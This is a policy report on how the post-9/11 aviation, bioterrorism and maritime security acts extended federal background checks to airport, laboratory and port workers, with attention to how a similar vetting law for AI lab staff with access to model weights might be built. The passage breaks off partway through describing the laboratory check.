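# How Congress Extended Federal Vetting to Private Workers After September 11, and What a Similar Law for AI Labs Would Need

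## Federal vetting of private workers before September 2001

Federal vetting is a check, run or ordered by the federal government and using government records, that decides whether a private worker may hold a job or have access to something. It covers airport mechanics, dock workers and microbiologists, among others, most of whom never see a classified document. Much of the present system comes from three acts that Congress passed between November 2001 and November 2002: the Aviation and Transportation Security Act for airports, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act (the Bioterrorism Act) for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, and the Maritime Transportation Security Act for ports. How much each act added depends on what the law already required on 10 September 2001, which differed a great deal between the three industries.

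Vetting in this sense differs from a security clearance, which is a federal finding that a person may see classified information. It also differs from an employer's own background check, in which the employer decides what counts against an applicant and uses references, court records and commercial databases, mostly without access to FBI files. Some employees of frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models) have access through their ordinary work to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Weights that a private company trains for its own business are not normally classified, so a clearance does not cover these employees, and the company cannot search terrorism or counter-intelligence records itself. Some people concerned about the theft of weights have therefore proposed federal vetting for lab staff. Such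 a law would need a statutory hook, meaning a place, material or activity that the law regulates and to which Congress can attach a duty to vet workers.

### Airports

Airport workers had the oldest check of the three groups. In May 1990, after the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, a presidential commission on aviation security recommended that Congress require a criminal history record check for airport employees, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the Federal Register (1995). This check is a fingerprint-based search of FBI criminal records. The commission also wanted the law to name the crimes that would bar someone from sensitive positions.

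The *Aviation Security Improvement Act of 1990* listed disqualifying crimes but let the FAA decide which checks were needed. The agency was to require "such employment investigations, including criminal history record check, as the Administrator determines necessary". This applied to people with unescorted access to aircraft or secured parts of airports, meaning they could enter without an authorized person alongside. A conviction in the previous ten years for a listed crime, such as murder, espionage, armed robbery or drug distribution, disqualified a person from these jobs. Workers had a right to a copy of any FBI record and could correct it before the employer made a final decision. The employer paid for the search.

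The FAA first tried to use this power in full in February 1992, when it proposed an FBI check for everyone with unescorted access. *Aviation Security* (2000), by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reports that airlines and airports objected to the cost and to having to escort new employees while they waited for results. The second objection had some force because a check then took up to 90 days.

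The rule that took effect on 31 January 1996 was much weaker. An applicant wrote down ten years of employment, and the airport or a company working there verified the latest five, often by telephone. Under the text that the FAA (2001) still had in force at the start of 2001, the airport operator could send fingerprints to the FBI only if one of four triggers appeared:

- the applicant could not account for a gap in employment of 12 months or more;
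- the applicant could not support statements on the form;
- the form contained significant inconsistencies;
- information came to light that pointed to a conviction for a listed crime.

Without a trigger, the airport could not request a federal check. In 1996 Congress extended this scheme to the screeners who searched passengers and bags, and the FAA applied it to new screeners from November 1998.

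The 12-month gap was a poor proxy for time in prison. The Inspector General cited Justice Department figures showing that 43 percent of violent felony convictions led to probation or to an average of seven months in jail, so someone could have such a conviction and no gap to explain. Compliance was also bad. At six airports, the auditors found no evidence of a complete investigation in 35 percent of the employee files they reviewed, and an unexplained gap but no FBI check in 15 percent. One Florida firm pleaded guilty to making false statements after it certified, on at least 70 occasions, background checks that nobody had done.

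Federal agents had arrested 53 holders of airport identification in a smuggling investigation at one major airport. Fifteen of them had FBI criminal records, but only one had a record for any of the 25 crimes then on the disqualifying list, and that crime came after the airport had issued the badge. The Office of Inspector General reasonably used this to argue for a longer list, but the other 38 had no FBI record, so no list of crimes would have kept them out.

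The best-known evidence from these years concerns physical access to secure areas, not the vetting of workers. In late 1998 and early 1999, the Inspector General's staff got into secure areas at eight major airports in 68 percent of their attempts and boarded aircraft 117 times. *U.S. Investigators Breeze Through Gaping Security Holes at Airports*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that following an employee through a door worked in 71 of 75 attempts, while driving through a vehicle gate worked in seven of 43. Some inspectors were in their seats and ready for departure when the test ended. The FAA then ran its own tests, and its testers got in unchallenged 40 percent of the time at 10 airports around the turn of 2000 and 31 percent of the time at 83 airports in February and March 2000.

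These tests measured whether doors and gates were secure and whether employees challenged strangers. *Airport Access Control* (1999), the Inspector General's report on the tests, attributed the failures to airports and airlines that did not limit access, employees who did not meet their security responsibilities, and weak FAA oversight and policy. The relevant evidence for better vetting is the review of personnel files, because an employee with a clean record can still leave a door open behind him. The Senate Commerce Committee's report, *Airport Security Improvement Act of 2000* (2000), gave the break-in figures but omitted the file review.

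The biggest change since 1992 was the speed of the check. The committee expected electronic fingerprint scanning to cut the wait from two weeks or more to about three days, at an FBI fee of less than $30 per applicant. Airport operators, whose industry had fought the earlier proposal, now supported checks for all. Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison introduced the bill in April 2000, the committee approved it without objection, and President Clinton signed it on 22 November.

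The *Airport Security Improvement Act of 2000* required an FBI check of every applicant for a screening job or for unescorted access. This took effect after 30 days at Category X airports, the FAA's class for the largest and most exposed, and after three years everywhere else. The Act also added felonies such as burglary, theft, bribery, fraud and aggravated assault to the list of disqualifying crimes. For the first two years, applicants could work for up to 45 days while the check was pending if their employment investigation was complete. Existing employees did not have to give fingerprints. In April the Inspector General had recommended initial and randomly repeated checks of all employees with access to secure areas, but the Act required only some of these. The Office of Inspector General called for the same checks again in *Controls Over Airport Identification Media* (2000), issued on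 7 December, two weeks after the Act was signed.

The result was a patchwork, which the preamble to the FAA's *Criminal History Records Checks* (2001) lays out group by group. For workers with unescorted access, it came to this:

| Worker's position on 10 September 2001 | Check under federal rules |
|---|---|
| In post since before 31 January 1996, any airport | None |
| Applied from 31 January 1996 to 22 December 2000, Category X airport | Employment history; FBI check only on a trigger |
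| Applied from 23 December 2000, Category X airport | FBI fingerprint check |
| Applied from 31 January 1996, other airports | Employment history; FBI check only on a trigger |

Screeners followed the same pattern, with November 1998 as the starting date instead of January 1996.

### Laboratories

Federal law regulated transfers of dangerous pathogens and toxins but did not require checks on the individuals who handled them. Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the federal government lists as severe threats to health or agriculture. In the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, signed in April 1996, Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services to list the agents dangerous to people and regulate their transfer. The CDC's *Additional Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Agents* (1996) implemented this mandate and took effect on 15 April 1997.

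The CDC (the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention) wrote its rule to regulate shipments of listed agents. A facility that wanted to send or receive an agent first had to register and show that its laboratories met the biosafety level for that agent. The CDC inspected the facility either before or after giving it a registration number. For each shipment, the sender and recipient filled in a federal form that named the agent, the quantity and the proposed use. A "responsible facility official", either a senior manager or a safety officer, signed the request, and the sender's official confirmed that the recipient's registration was valid. Lying on the form was a federal crime, and a copy went to a central repository open to law enforcement.

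The official's signature was the closest thing to a check on the scientist. It certified that the researcher was officially affiliated with the facility and that the laboratory was suitable for the agent. Nobody searched criminal, immigration or intelligence records. *Laboratory Biosafety Regulation*, a comparison of the law before and after 2002, confirms that the earlier rules did not require background checks or limit access to people who needed it. Once an agent was inside a registered facility, researchers there could pass it to one another if the facility recorded the name, place, amount and date.

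The larger gap was that the rules covered transfers but not possession. A laboratory that already had anthrax in its freezer, and neither shipped nor received any, had nothing to report. This was partly a deliberate choice, because the CDC wanted to protect the public without encumbering research or creating a large new federal apparatus. Not all scientists favoured it. A witness for the American Society for Microbiology told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2001) that in 1999 the society had testified to the House in favour of registering every facility that possessed select agents. By the time of that Senate hearing, in November 2001, anthrax had been sent through the mail, and UPI's *Congress pushes bioterrorism bill* (2001) described senators looking at "glaring loopholes" in the law.

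### Ports

Port workers faced no general federal check in September 2001. The Coast Guard had screened waterfront workers in the 1950s under emergency powers that remained in law, but the programme had long been dormant. The agency reviewed the criminal records of merchant seamen when it issued their documents, but it did not check the crane operators, clerks and truck drivers who worked ashore.

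States set up the existing checks on port workers to fight crime in general. In the Port of New York and New Jersey, a two-state Waterfront Commission, created in 1953 with the consent of Congress to fight racketeering on the piers, had registered or licensed dock workers for decades and could reject people for their criminal records. Florida, worried about drug smuggling and cargo theft, had a newer law that called for fingerprint-based criminal history checks of people working in restricted areas of its seaports. By including current employees, the law went further than Congress had gone for airports in 2000. But there was no national list of disqualifying crimes for dock workers, and no credential that a driver could use at ports in different states. A federal port security bill was pending in the summer of 2001.

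### What the three laws added

The three acts, in the order in which President George W. Bush signed them, are these:

| Law | Public law number | Date signed | What is controlled | Who runs the check | Main place in the U.S. Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation and Transportation Security Act | 107-71 | 19 November 2001 | Unescorted access to secured airport areas and aircraft; screening jobs | Airport or airline takes fingerprints, FBI searches its files, Transportation Security Administration (TSA) searches other records | 49 U.S.C. 44936 |
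| Bioterrorism Act | 107-188 | 12 June 2002 | Possession, use and transfer of select agents | Justice Department, through the FBI | 42 U.S.C. 262a; 7 U.S.C. 8401 |
| Maritime Transportation Security Act | 107-295 | 25 November 2002 | Unescorted access to secure areas of ports and vessels | TSA, using FBI and other federal records | 46 U.S.C. 70105 |

Vetting changed least at airports. The FAA ordered fingerprint checks for all current holders of unescorted access on 6 December 2001, and its staff had written that rule before Congress passed the aviation act. The agency maintained that existing law already gave it the authority. If so, it could have fingerprinted the whole airport workforce at any time in the 1990s, but cost, delay and industry opposition stopped it. The new act required the checks and added a search that had no precedent in the airport rules. *Employment investigations and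 restrictions*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the investigation to include available law enforcement databases and the records of other governmental and international agencies, as far as practicable. TSA conducts this wider search through the security threat assessment, which checks a transport worker against criminal, immigration and terrorism records.

For laboratories, Congress kept the list of agents and the registration of facilities, and added nearly all the rules about individuals. Facilities now had to register possession as well as transfer, limit access to people with a legitimate need, and send those people's names to the Justice Department. The department's check, run by the FBI, is called the security risk assessment. The implementing rule in the Federal Register (2002) lists it among the new requirements, along with security plans and inspections. A few months earlier,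 in October 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act had made it a crime for a "restricted person", someone in a category barred by federal criminal law, to possess select agents. *Laboratory Biosafety Regulation* notes that the act came with no matching regulatory scheme, so a laboratory had no federal procedure for finding out whether an employee was a restricted person.

Almost all of the port check was new at the federal level. The maritime act created the Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC), a biometric card for anyone with unescorted access to a secure area. Its limits on disqualification drew little from the airport rules. The National Employment Law Project points out in *A Summary of the New Federal Security Standards Regulating Transportation Workers* (2005) that Congress limited the port check to felonies with a conviction in the past seven years or a release from prison in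 the past five, while airport workers could lose access over some misdemeanours up to ten years old. Port workers, unlike airport workers, could also ask for a waiver, which grants access despite a disqualifying record, whereas an appeal disputes the record.

An inherited vetting system may have helped the airports start quickly, but the laboratories started quickly without one. The airport checks covered all workers within a year of the aviation act, whereas TSA had not yet proposed its rules for the port card by March 2005, according to the National Employment Law Project. The laboratories had no personnel check to build on, yet the government published their rule six months after the Bioterrorism Act was signed, based on the signing date given by APHIS (2005), the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health agency. Congress had ordered an interim rule for the laboratories and set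 its effective date in the statute.

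## How the three laws were passed, 2001 to 2002

Almost nobody in Congress voted against the final versions of the three laws. The aviation act drew the most opposition, with nine votes against it in the House. Members had argued more over earlier versions, but few of those arguments concerned the vetting of workers. They disagreed about who would employ airport screeners and who would pay for port security. The port law is the clearest case of bargaining over the vetting itself, and unions took part in that bargaining.

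When the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill, a conference committee of members from both chambers negotiates a single text, and each chamber then votes on it. All three laws went through this process.

| | Aviation and Transportation Security Act | Bioterrorism Act | Maritime Transportation Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | S. 1447 (House text from H.R. 3150) | H.R. 3448 | S. 1214 (House text from H.R. 3983) |
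| Senate first passed its version | 11 October 2001 | 20 December 2001 | 20 December 2001 |
| House first passed its version | 1 November 2001 | 12 December 2001 | 4 June 2002 |
| Final House vote | 16 November 2001, 410–9 | 22 May 2002, 425–1 | 14 November 2002, no recorded vote |
| Final Senate vote | 16 November 2001, voice vote | 23 May 2002, 98–0 | 14 November 2002, 95–0 |
| Days from 11 September 2001 to signature | 69 | 274 | 440 |

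### Airports

The hijackers of 11 September boarded as passengers, so attention turned to the people who screened passengers. Airlines were responsible for screening and mostly hired contractors to do it. In June 2000 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, had found that screeners did not detect dangerous objects well enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack*, the main question in Congress was how far the federal government should take over screening.

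Senator Ernest Hollings, the South Carolina Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, wanted federal employees to staff the airport checkpoints. His bill, S. 1447, put them under the Attorney General. The FAA estimated that this would require 28,000 full-time staff and cost roughly $1.8 billion a year. Supporters argued that profit-driven contractors had performed badly for years and that federal officers were the best way to restore public confidence in flying. Critics expected an expensive bureaucracy in which civil service rules would make it hard to dismiss bad screeners. The Senate passed the bill 100 to 0, one month after the attacks.

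The House was much more divided. Republican leaders and President Bush backed H.R. 3150, introduced by Representative Don Young of Alaska. The bill created the TSA inside the Department of Transportation and did not specify whether screeners had to be federal employees. Most of its supporters wanted contractors to do the screening under uniformed federal supervision. On 1 November the House rejected the Senate's text by 218 votes to 214, then passed Young's bill by 286 to 139.

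The conferees compromised by giving the Senate federal screeners at all but five airports within a year and giving the House its new agency in the Department of Transportation. Airports could go back to contractors three years after enactment. Both chambers had already proposed a charge of up to $2.50 per passenger, so funding did not hold up the deal. The Senate version charged airlines, while the House version charged passengers and let the government bill airlines for any shortfall.

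This bill also included the check on airport workers. The Senate's stricter text required new background checks for existing employees who had not had one in the previous five years, and it required guards to screen airline, airport and shop staff before they entered restricted areas. The House text required the new agency to set standards for screening people and vehicles with access to secure areas, but left most details open. The final act required background checks, including national security checks, of everyone with access to secure areas.

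There is good evidence that the worker check caused no open fight. The Congressional Research Service counted only two major conflicts in the conference, over who would employ the screeners and which agency would be in charge. Its summary of the act lists the worker check alongside guns for pilots and electronic passenger lists. In April 2002, Business Week wrote that the idea of removing felons from the workforce had "sailed through Congress" in the aviation bill. Senator Bob Graham of Florida later placed the article in the Congressional Record (2002).

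We can only infer why nobody fought it. The dispute over screeners may have distracted people who would otherwise have objected, including unions. A simpler explanation is that Congress had already accepted the principle when it ordered FBI checks for new applicants in November 2000. In 2001 it only had to extend those checks to more people and more records, and there is no sign that supporters had to make concessions to get it passed.

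The same compromise limited federal screening jobs to US citizens, which excluded even permanent residents with clean records. Neither the laboratory law nor the port law had such a strict nationality rule.

### Laboratories

The laboratory law followed a different attack. In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and to two Democratic senators, Tom Daschle, the majority leader, and Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. An aide opened the letter to Daschle in a Senate office building on 15 October, and the building was then closed for about three months. Investigators did not know who had sent the letters, and the government did not have a complete list of laboratories that held anthrax. In 2008, years after Congress had written the law, the FBI publicly attributed the letters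 to Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist with authorised access to anthrax.

Congress first responded in the USA PATRIOT Act, a broad anti-terrorism law that passed the House by 357 to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. Bush signed it on 26 October, eleven days after Daschle's aide opened the letter. Section 817 banned restricted persons from possessing, shipping or transporting select agents. According to *Laboratory Biosafety Regulation*, it also made it a crime for anyone to hold a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that research or other peaceful purposes could not reasonably justify.

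Most of the categories of restricted person, such as convicted felons, fugitives and users of illegal drugs, match those in the federal law on who may not own a gun. Judging by the similar wording, the drafters very probably borrowed from that law. Section 817's main addition was to bar nationals of countries that the United States listed as state sponsors of terrorism, unless they were permanent residents. In 2001 the listed countries were Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

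The Justice Department sent Congress its proposals for an anti-terrorism law in September, before doctors diagnosed the first anthrax case, so the anthrax letters cannot explain the act as a whole. They may well have made members less willing to question section 817.

Laboratories still needed a way to find out whom the ban covered. Congress addressed this in H.R. 3448. Representative Billy Tauzin of Louisiana, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led the bill through the House, which passed it 418 to 2 in December. Like the aviation bill, it covered many other subjects, including medical stockpiles and the protection of food and drinking water. The rules on pathogens made up one of its titles.

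Both chambers wanted to screen laboratory staff, but they disagreed about how much suspicion should count. The members who negotiated the final text explained the difference in a statement printed with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002* (2002). The Senate wanted to look only for restricted persons and people named in a warrant for terrorism. The House also wanted to find people under investigation for involvement in terrorist or criminal organisations, and people suspected of spying for a foreign country.

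The conference version was closer to the House bill than to the Senate's. The conferees kept the two House categories and added a third, for people reasonably suspected of federal crimes of terrorism. They also extended screening to whoever registered the laboratory, which neither bill had done. But they rewrote the House categories to require an objective basis for the government's suspicion, and they made refusal automatic only for restricted persons. Officials could decide what to do about people in the other categories. The conferees said they allowed this discretion because such investigations were sensitive, and they denied that it set a less strict standard for potential terrorists. The rewriting seems to have been a concession to get the Senate to accept the wider categories, but the conferees did not describe it as a trade.

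What universities and scientists obtained is easier to establish. The managers attributed a group of changes to "concerns within the academic and research communities" about slow or inaccurate checks:

- the Attorney General and the health secretary had to act promptly on each name;
- a laboratory could ask for a faster decision if it showed good cause;
- a person whom the department refused could ask the health secretary to review the decision, and could then go to court.

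The third concession was limited, since the government could still show secret evidence to the reviewing official or the judge without showing it to the researcher.

Researchers also benefited from a requirement that the first regulations minimise disruption to projects already under way. This mattered to the managers because the regulations would take effect at about the time that the National Institutes of Health began awarding its 2003 research grants, some of them for work on select agents. They asked the health department to encourage applicants to start registration and screening while their grant applications were pending. Judging by the timing, universities that hoped for this money probably wanted quick checks and had less reason to oppose checks altogether. The American Society for Microbiology had wanted tighter rules anyway.

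Foreign researchers had the most to lose from the new rules. Section 817 already made it a crime for a doctoral student from Iran without permanent residence to possess anthrax, so the conference managers treated refusal as compulsory, and the law gave the university no way to request an exception. The conference bill added no further bar based on nationality, so a French or Chinese postdoctoral researcher could still work with anthrax if the check found nothing else disqualifying.

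The conferees were more flexible about agents that threaten crops and livestock. They added a subtitle on these agents, which neither chamber had passed, and used the same categories for screening. This time they did not require officials to refuse anyone, because it was not a federal crime for a restricted person to possess an agent that only the Agriculture Department listed. Officials could therefore decide each case, including that of a researcher from one of the seven countries. The conferees gave only this legal reason for the difference. In their statement, they credited the academic community with changes on speed and accuracy but did not mention lobbying over nationality, so any claim that universities kept the nationality rule narrow would be a guess.

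Drug companies gained more from the conference than clinical laboratories did. Approved medical products were generally exempt unless the health secretary decided that a particular product needed more control. The managers gave the example of Botox, which contains botulinum toxin, a select agent. Doctors could go on injecting it without registering. A company running a clinical trial with an unapproved product could apply for an exemption and expect an answer within 14 days. Clinical laboratories kept their exemption for samples they received for diagnosis, but could no longer store an agent for reference without registering. The managers said this practice was inconsistent with the law's purpose, which was to make everyone who kept a select agent register.

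The managers also reported that, under the existing programme, the health department had inspected only 20 percent of registered facilities since 1997, and almost none before registration. Congress nevertheless gave the department a much larger job, and authorised whatever sums might be necessary without knowing how many laboratories would register.

University lawyers still had worries after the law passed. *Laboratory Biosafety Regulation*, written mainly for universities, warned that the duty to limit access to people with a "need" could be hard to comply with because Congress had given no criteria for it. It also warned that the checks might take some time despite the word "prompt", and that it was unclear whether the faster procedure would help. The managers had written that the laboratory or employer was primarily responsible for screening employees, but the paper reassured universities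 that the text of the law only required the laboratory to submit names, and that the Justice Department did the searching.

### Ports

The port law began as a measure against ordinary crime. In 1998 Graham asked President Clinton for a commission on crime at seaports, and Clinton set one up in April 1999. It focused mainly on drugs, smuggled people and stolen cargo. At a Senate hearing on the commission's findings, one speaker said a car stolen in Kentucky on Tuesday could leave the country through Charleston on Wednesday.

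The commission finished its report in the autumn of 2000. It rated security at the ports it surveyed as poor to fair, and good in a few cases. Many ports did not issue identification cards that could restrict access to vessels and cargo. Hollings wrote S. 1214, the Port and Maritime Security Act, to put the recommendations into law. The Commerce Committee approved it unanimously in August 2001, a month before the attacks. Senators then changed the bill to focus more on terrorism, and the full Senate passed it in December without dissent.

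At this stage the worker check resembled the one at airports, and Business Week compared the two. People's World, a left-wing newspaper that opposed the bill, reported that the bill would disqualify workers for 23 crimes, including burglary, theft, fraud and some drug offences, going back as far as ten years. Such a list is easier to justify in a bill about cargo theft than in a law against terrorism, and the unions concentrated on this weakness.

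The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), which represents dockworkers on the West Coast, led much of the resistance. The Teamsters, many of whose members drive trucks, also objected. Both unions argued that a worker who had served a sentence should not lose his job for the same offence years later. Steve Stallone, an ILWU spokesman, called this "double jeopardy" in The Militant, a socialist newspaper. He also asked whether including sedition among the disqualifying offences could affect members who had protested against the World Trade Organization.

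Employers took a different view. The American Trucking Associations supported criminal background checks but asked for protection from liability, because it feared that applicants who failed one would sue the companies that turned them away. It also worried about the cost and delay of a check involving several agencies. The surviving accounts include little from the wider shipping industry about workers. FreightWaves' *House Introduces Seaport Security Bill* reported that the World Shipping Council found the push for legislation unclear, and that shippers, importers, ports and others had concerns about the House bill.

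The ILWU tried to limit the background check rather than defeat it. In 2007 the union explained that most of Congress had supported checks after the attacks, so it had worked to restrict them to "terrorism security risks" and to secure due process for workers who failed. Its newsletters and testimony from the time fit this account. In an article published by ILWU Local 142, its Hawaii branch, the union claimed credit for an appeals process in the Senate bill and set out what it would ask of the House. It wanted to exempt anyone with ten or more years on the waterfront, and to require the government to show that a worker with a criminal record posed a terrorist risk before barring him. It was also trying to arrange for members who failed the check to work in less sensitive parts of the ports.

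On 13 February 2002, Peter Peyton testified on behalf of 60,000 ILWU members at a House subcommittee hearing on credentials for port workers (Peyton 2002, *Testimony of Peter Peyton*). The aviation bill, by contrast, had gone from introduction to signature in less than two months, which left little time for this kind of hearing.

House leaders also objected to Hollings's bill, but their objections were about cargo. Young called it "stupid" because it relied on the US government to search incoming ships instead of making foreign ports improve their security. His committee produced H.R. 3983, the Maritime Transportation Antiterrorism Act. In the House debate on 4 June (Congressional Record, 2002), one supporter praised the act for requiring a review of weaknesses at ports and better coordination between federal, state and local authorities. The House passed it that day, almost six months after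 the Senate had passed Hollings's bill.

The conference then stalled over money. The Senate wanted a user fee to pay for port security, modeled on the charge for air passengers. Opponents in the House called it a tax, and pointed out that the Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House, not the Senate. Hollings told the Senate he had offered to let the House introduce the conference text as its own bill, which the Senate would then approve, but this did not work. Graham said disagreement over funding was the main reason the bill had spent four months in conference.

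A survey of 52 ports put the cost of improvements at more than $2.2 billion, and Hollings thought the government would need at least $4 billion to carry out the act. Ports had applied for over $700 million in security grants when only $93 million was available. The Senate eventually gave up the fee. The act authorised grants and gave the administration six months to propose a way of paying, as it was required to do. Hollings credited Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, with breaking the deadlock. When reporters asked Hollings whether he had given in because Republicans had just won the November elections, he said he had done so before the elections.

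The worker check does not appear to have caused the delay, although negotiators had to settle it in the same months. On the day of the final vote, Hollings told the Senate that the White House, the unions, both parties and both chambers had "worked out those background checks on union employees". He contrasted this with the bill to create the Department of Homeland Security, which the Senate was then debating and which had stalled over the employment rights of the department's staff. He also assured senators that the check would cover people who worked in secure areas, not everyone who came to fill a drinks machine.

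The unions' account matches his. Larry Willis, general counsel of the transport unions' department at the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, testified in May 2006 at a hearing published in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Transportation Security Administration's Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC) Program* (2011). He said the unions had worked directly with members of Congress in negotiating section 70105, the part of the act on the worker check. A waiver had been "a major priority" for them. He called the section an imperfect compromise, but with important protections.

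Hollings, a senator, and Willis, a union lawyer, gave the same account from different sides, more than three years apart, and the text of the act supports it, although each had a reason to exaggerate how well they had done. The unions obtained both an appeal and a waiver. The act also limited the use of felony convictions to crimes that could make someone a terrorism security risk, which was the ILWU's main request, and shortened the period for which convictions counted. The ILWU did not get the exemption it wanted for workers with ten years' service. The act left the government to decide which crimes made someone a terrorism risk, and in 2006 TSA proposed a list that included felonies involving dishonesty, fraud and misrepresentation. Willis complained that under this rule a conviction for writing bad checks could make a dockworker a security risk.

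It is less clear why the unions did so well. They had influence with Hollings and other Democrats, who controlled the Senate for most of this period. In the autumn of 2002, a labour dispute closed 29 West Coast ports at a reported cost of $1 billion a day, which may have reminded members how much damage a conflict on the docks could do. But in the final debate, senators mentioned the shutdown only to show the ports' economic importance and did not connect it with the checks.

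Some senators thought the conference had given away too much, though not to the unions. Dianne Feinstein of California called the result "too little, too late" and complained that most of the text was about running the Coast Guard. She objected to the weak rules on cargo and containers but endorsed the card for port workers. Lott endorsed it too, and could not believe that the country did not already have one. He asked only that the government approve new workers quickly in businesses with high turnover, such as towing on inland waterways.

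The longer negotiation over the port law seems to have won port workers protections that Congress did not give drivers who carry hazardous materials. Congress required background checks for those drivers in Section 1012 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which it passed within seven weeks of the attacks. According to Willis, that section gave the government wider discretion than the port law over which crimes to count and how far back to look. Drivers later got a waiver process, but only because TSA chose to copy it from the port law.

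## Choosing which workers and which access the law covers

A vetting law needs a trigger, the fact about someone's work that makes a check compulsory. The trigger is the person's job in the airport law, entry to an area in the port law, and access to a material in the laboratory law. This choice largely determines how many people the government must check. All three laws let an agency or a private company decide part of who is covered, so the number can change without a new vote in Congress.

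| | Airports | Ports | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A job with access to aircraft or a secured area | Entry to a secure area | Access to a listed pathogen or toxin |
| Who sets the boundary | Congress names the jobs; TSA designates the areas | The owner proposes an area in its security plan; the government approves it | The health department lists the agents; the laboratory decides who needs them |
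| Escorted people | Need a check if they regularly have escorted access | Need no check | May enter to clean or repair, but not to handle agents |
| People already in the job | A separate clause covered them | Same rule as for newcomers | Same rule as for newcomers |
| Who sets the check in motion | The employer | The worker, who applies for a card | The laboratory, which submits the name |

### Airports

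Section 44936 of the U.S. Code covers anyone who holds or applies for a job with unescorted access to an airline's aircraft, or to a secured area of an airport that airlines use. It also covers anyone who "may permit other individuals to have unescorted access", so a manager who approves badges needs a check even if he never goes near an aircraft. Screeners and their supervisors are covered too, and TSA may add other people with security duties over baggage or cargo.

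Congress chose the jobs but left TSA to designate the secured areas. Each airport then applies the rules through a government-approved security programme. The FAA's December 2001 rule tied the check to the Security Identification Display Area, the part of an airport where people with unescorted access must display an approved badge. It included the areas near the terminal where aircraft taxi and any others needed for security.

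An airline or airport may not employ someone in one of these jobs without the check, unless TSA approves a plan with other security arrangements. Congress kept two older exemptions, for government employees who had passed a criminal records check to get their jobs and for foreign airline crews under separate security arrangements. The 2001 act ended a third, for some people with long-standing access to customs areas.

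Escorted visitors do not normally need a check, but in 2001 Congress made an exception for people who "regularly" have escorted access. In a January 2003 letter, the Transportation Department's Inspector General gave examples such as contractors who cater for or fuel aircraft, deliver parts, make repairs or work on construction projects. Some of them may know an airfield as well as the staff do, so the exception makes sense. But Congress did not define "regularly" or set a deadline, and almost 14 months after the act became law, TSA had not put the exception into effect.

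TSA's draft rule did not define the term either. It listed four conditions under which escorted people could avoid a check, one of which was being screened before entry. The Inspector General objected that the draft did not make clear how thorough this screening would be. He also pointed out that the draft required only a criminal history check, although the act also required an employment investigation. He thought the employment history mattered most for foreign nationals who had been in the country only a few years, because American records would contain little about them.

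Existing employees, whom Congress had left out in 2000, were the largest group the airport rules had missed. *Public Law 107–71* (2001), the aviation act, required "a new background check" for everyone who held one of the listed jobs on the day it became law. TSA could phase in the checks by order, without the usual procedure for making regulations.

In practice, the FAA's rule reached these workers first, in three steps:

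- Anyone with unescorted access and a conviction for a listed crime since 6 December 1991 had to report it by 7 January 2002 and hand in the badge.
- Airports and airlines had until 6 December 2002 to submit fingerprints for everyone who had not had an FBI check under the earlier rules. After that date, nobody could keep unescorted access without one.
- If the FBI search found a disqualifying conviction from the previous ten years, the airport had to suspend the person's access immediately.

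The FAA's rule was narrower than the act in one respect. The act called for a new check of everyone already in these jobs, but the FAA did not require new fingerprints from people who had already had an FBI check under its rules. The agency said its rule still met the act's requirement for criminal checks. Airports had sent few fingerprints to the FBI before December 2000, so most of the existing checks were probably less than a year old and repeating them would have found little.

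Congress deleted the clause on existing employees in 2018, after it had served its purpose. The law still covers those employees because its main provision applies to anyone "employed in, or applying for" one of the jobs.

TSA kept extending the checks to more workers. By January 2003 it had ordered criminal history checks for everyone who worked in the "sterile area", the concourses beyond the passenger checkpoints. AviationPros' *Lawmakers Screen Airport Workers* describes a later policy of checking everyone who worked at airports, "from taxi drivers to gift shop clerks". This policy went well beyond the jobs Congress had listed, since few taxi drivers have access to aircraft.

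### Ports

Under the U.S. Code's *Transportation worker identification credentials*, the Department of Homeland Security must keep people out of a port's secure areas unless they hold a TWIC and the security plan for that facility or vessel authorises them to be there. Anyone else needs an escort who meets both conditions. A TWIC alone therefore does not allow a crane operator from Savannah to walk into a terminal in Seattle. The law also forbids admitting anyone who does not meet these rules.

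The owner of the terminal or ship writes the security plan and proposes which areas to secure, and the government must approve the plan. The section on worker cards does not specify how large a secure area should be or what it should contain, so owners have considerable influence over how many workers need cards.

The section also lists eight groups who can receive a card. Three qualify because they have unescorted access to a secure area. Ship's pilots, who guide vessels in and out of harbour, qualify with or without that access, as do people with access to "security sensitive information", as the department defines it. That last group is the only one in the three coverage provisions defined by access to information. It is the closest parallel to a rule for model weights, which an employee may be able to copy without entering any particular room. A final category lets the department add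 others, including port employees not covered elsewhere in the list.

The port law has no rule for people who are regularly escorted. As written, it would let a contractor work under escort every day for years without a check, unless the department used its power to add him to the list. The main safeguard is probably that the owner has to pay a cardholder to accompany him. Congress later told the department to work with owners so that people waiting for a new or replacement card could work under escort, but it did not require owners to provide escorts.

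The rule applies to entry, so it covers existing port workers without a special clause. A docker with 20 years' service needs a card to go through the gate, just as a new recruit does, which is why the ILWU had wanted an exemption for long-serving members. Congress did let the department issue a card to someone who had already passed the similar check for drivers who carry hazardous materials.

### Laboratories

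The laboratory law, the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, begins by requiring the health secretary to list every agent and toxin that could pose a severe threat to public health. The secretary must consider how badly an agent harms people, how contagious it is, how it spreads, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. The secretary must also consult other agencies and scientific experts, and review the list at least every two years. Neither the airport provision nor the port provision requires a similar regular review of what it covers.

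The check then works as follows:

1. The laboratory registers with the government because it possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent.
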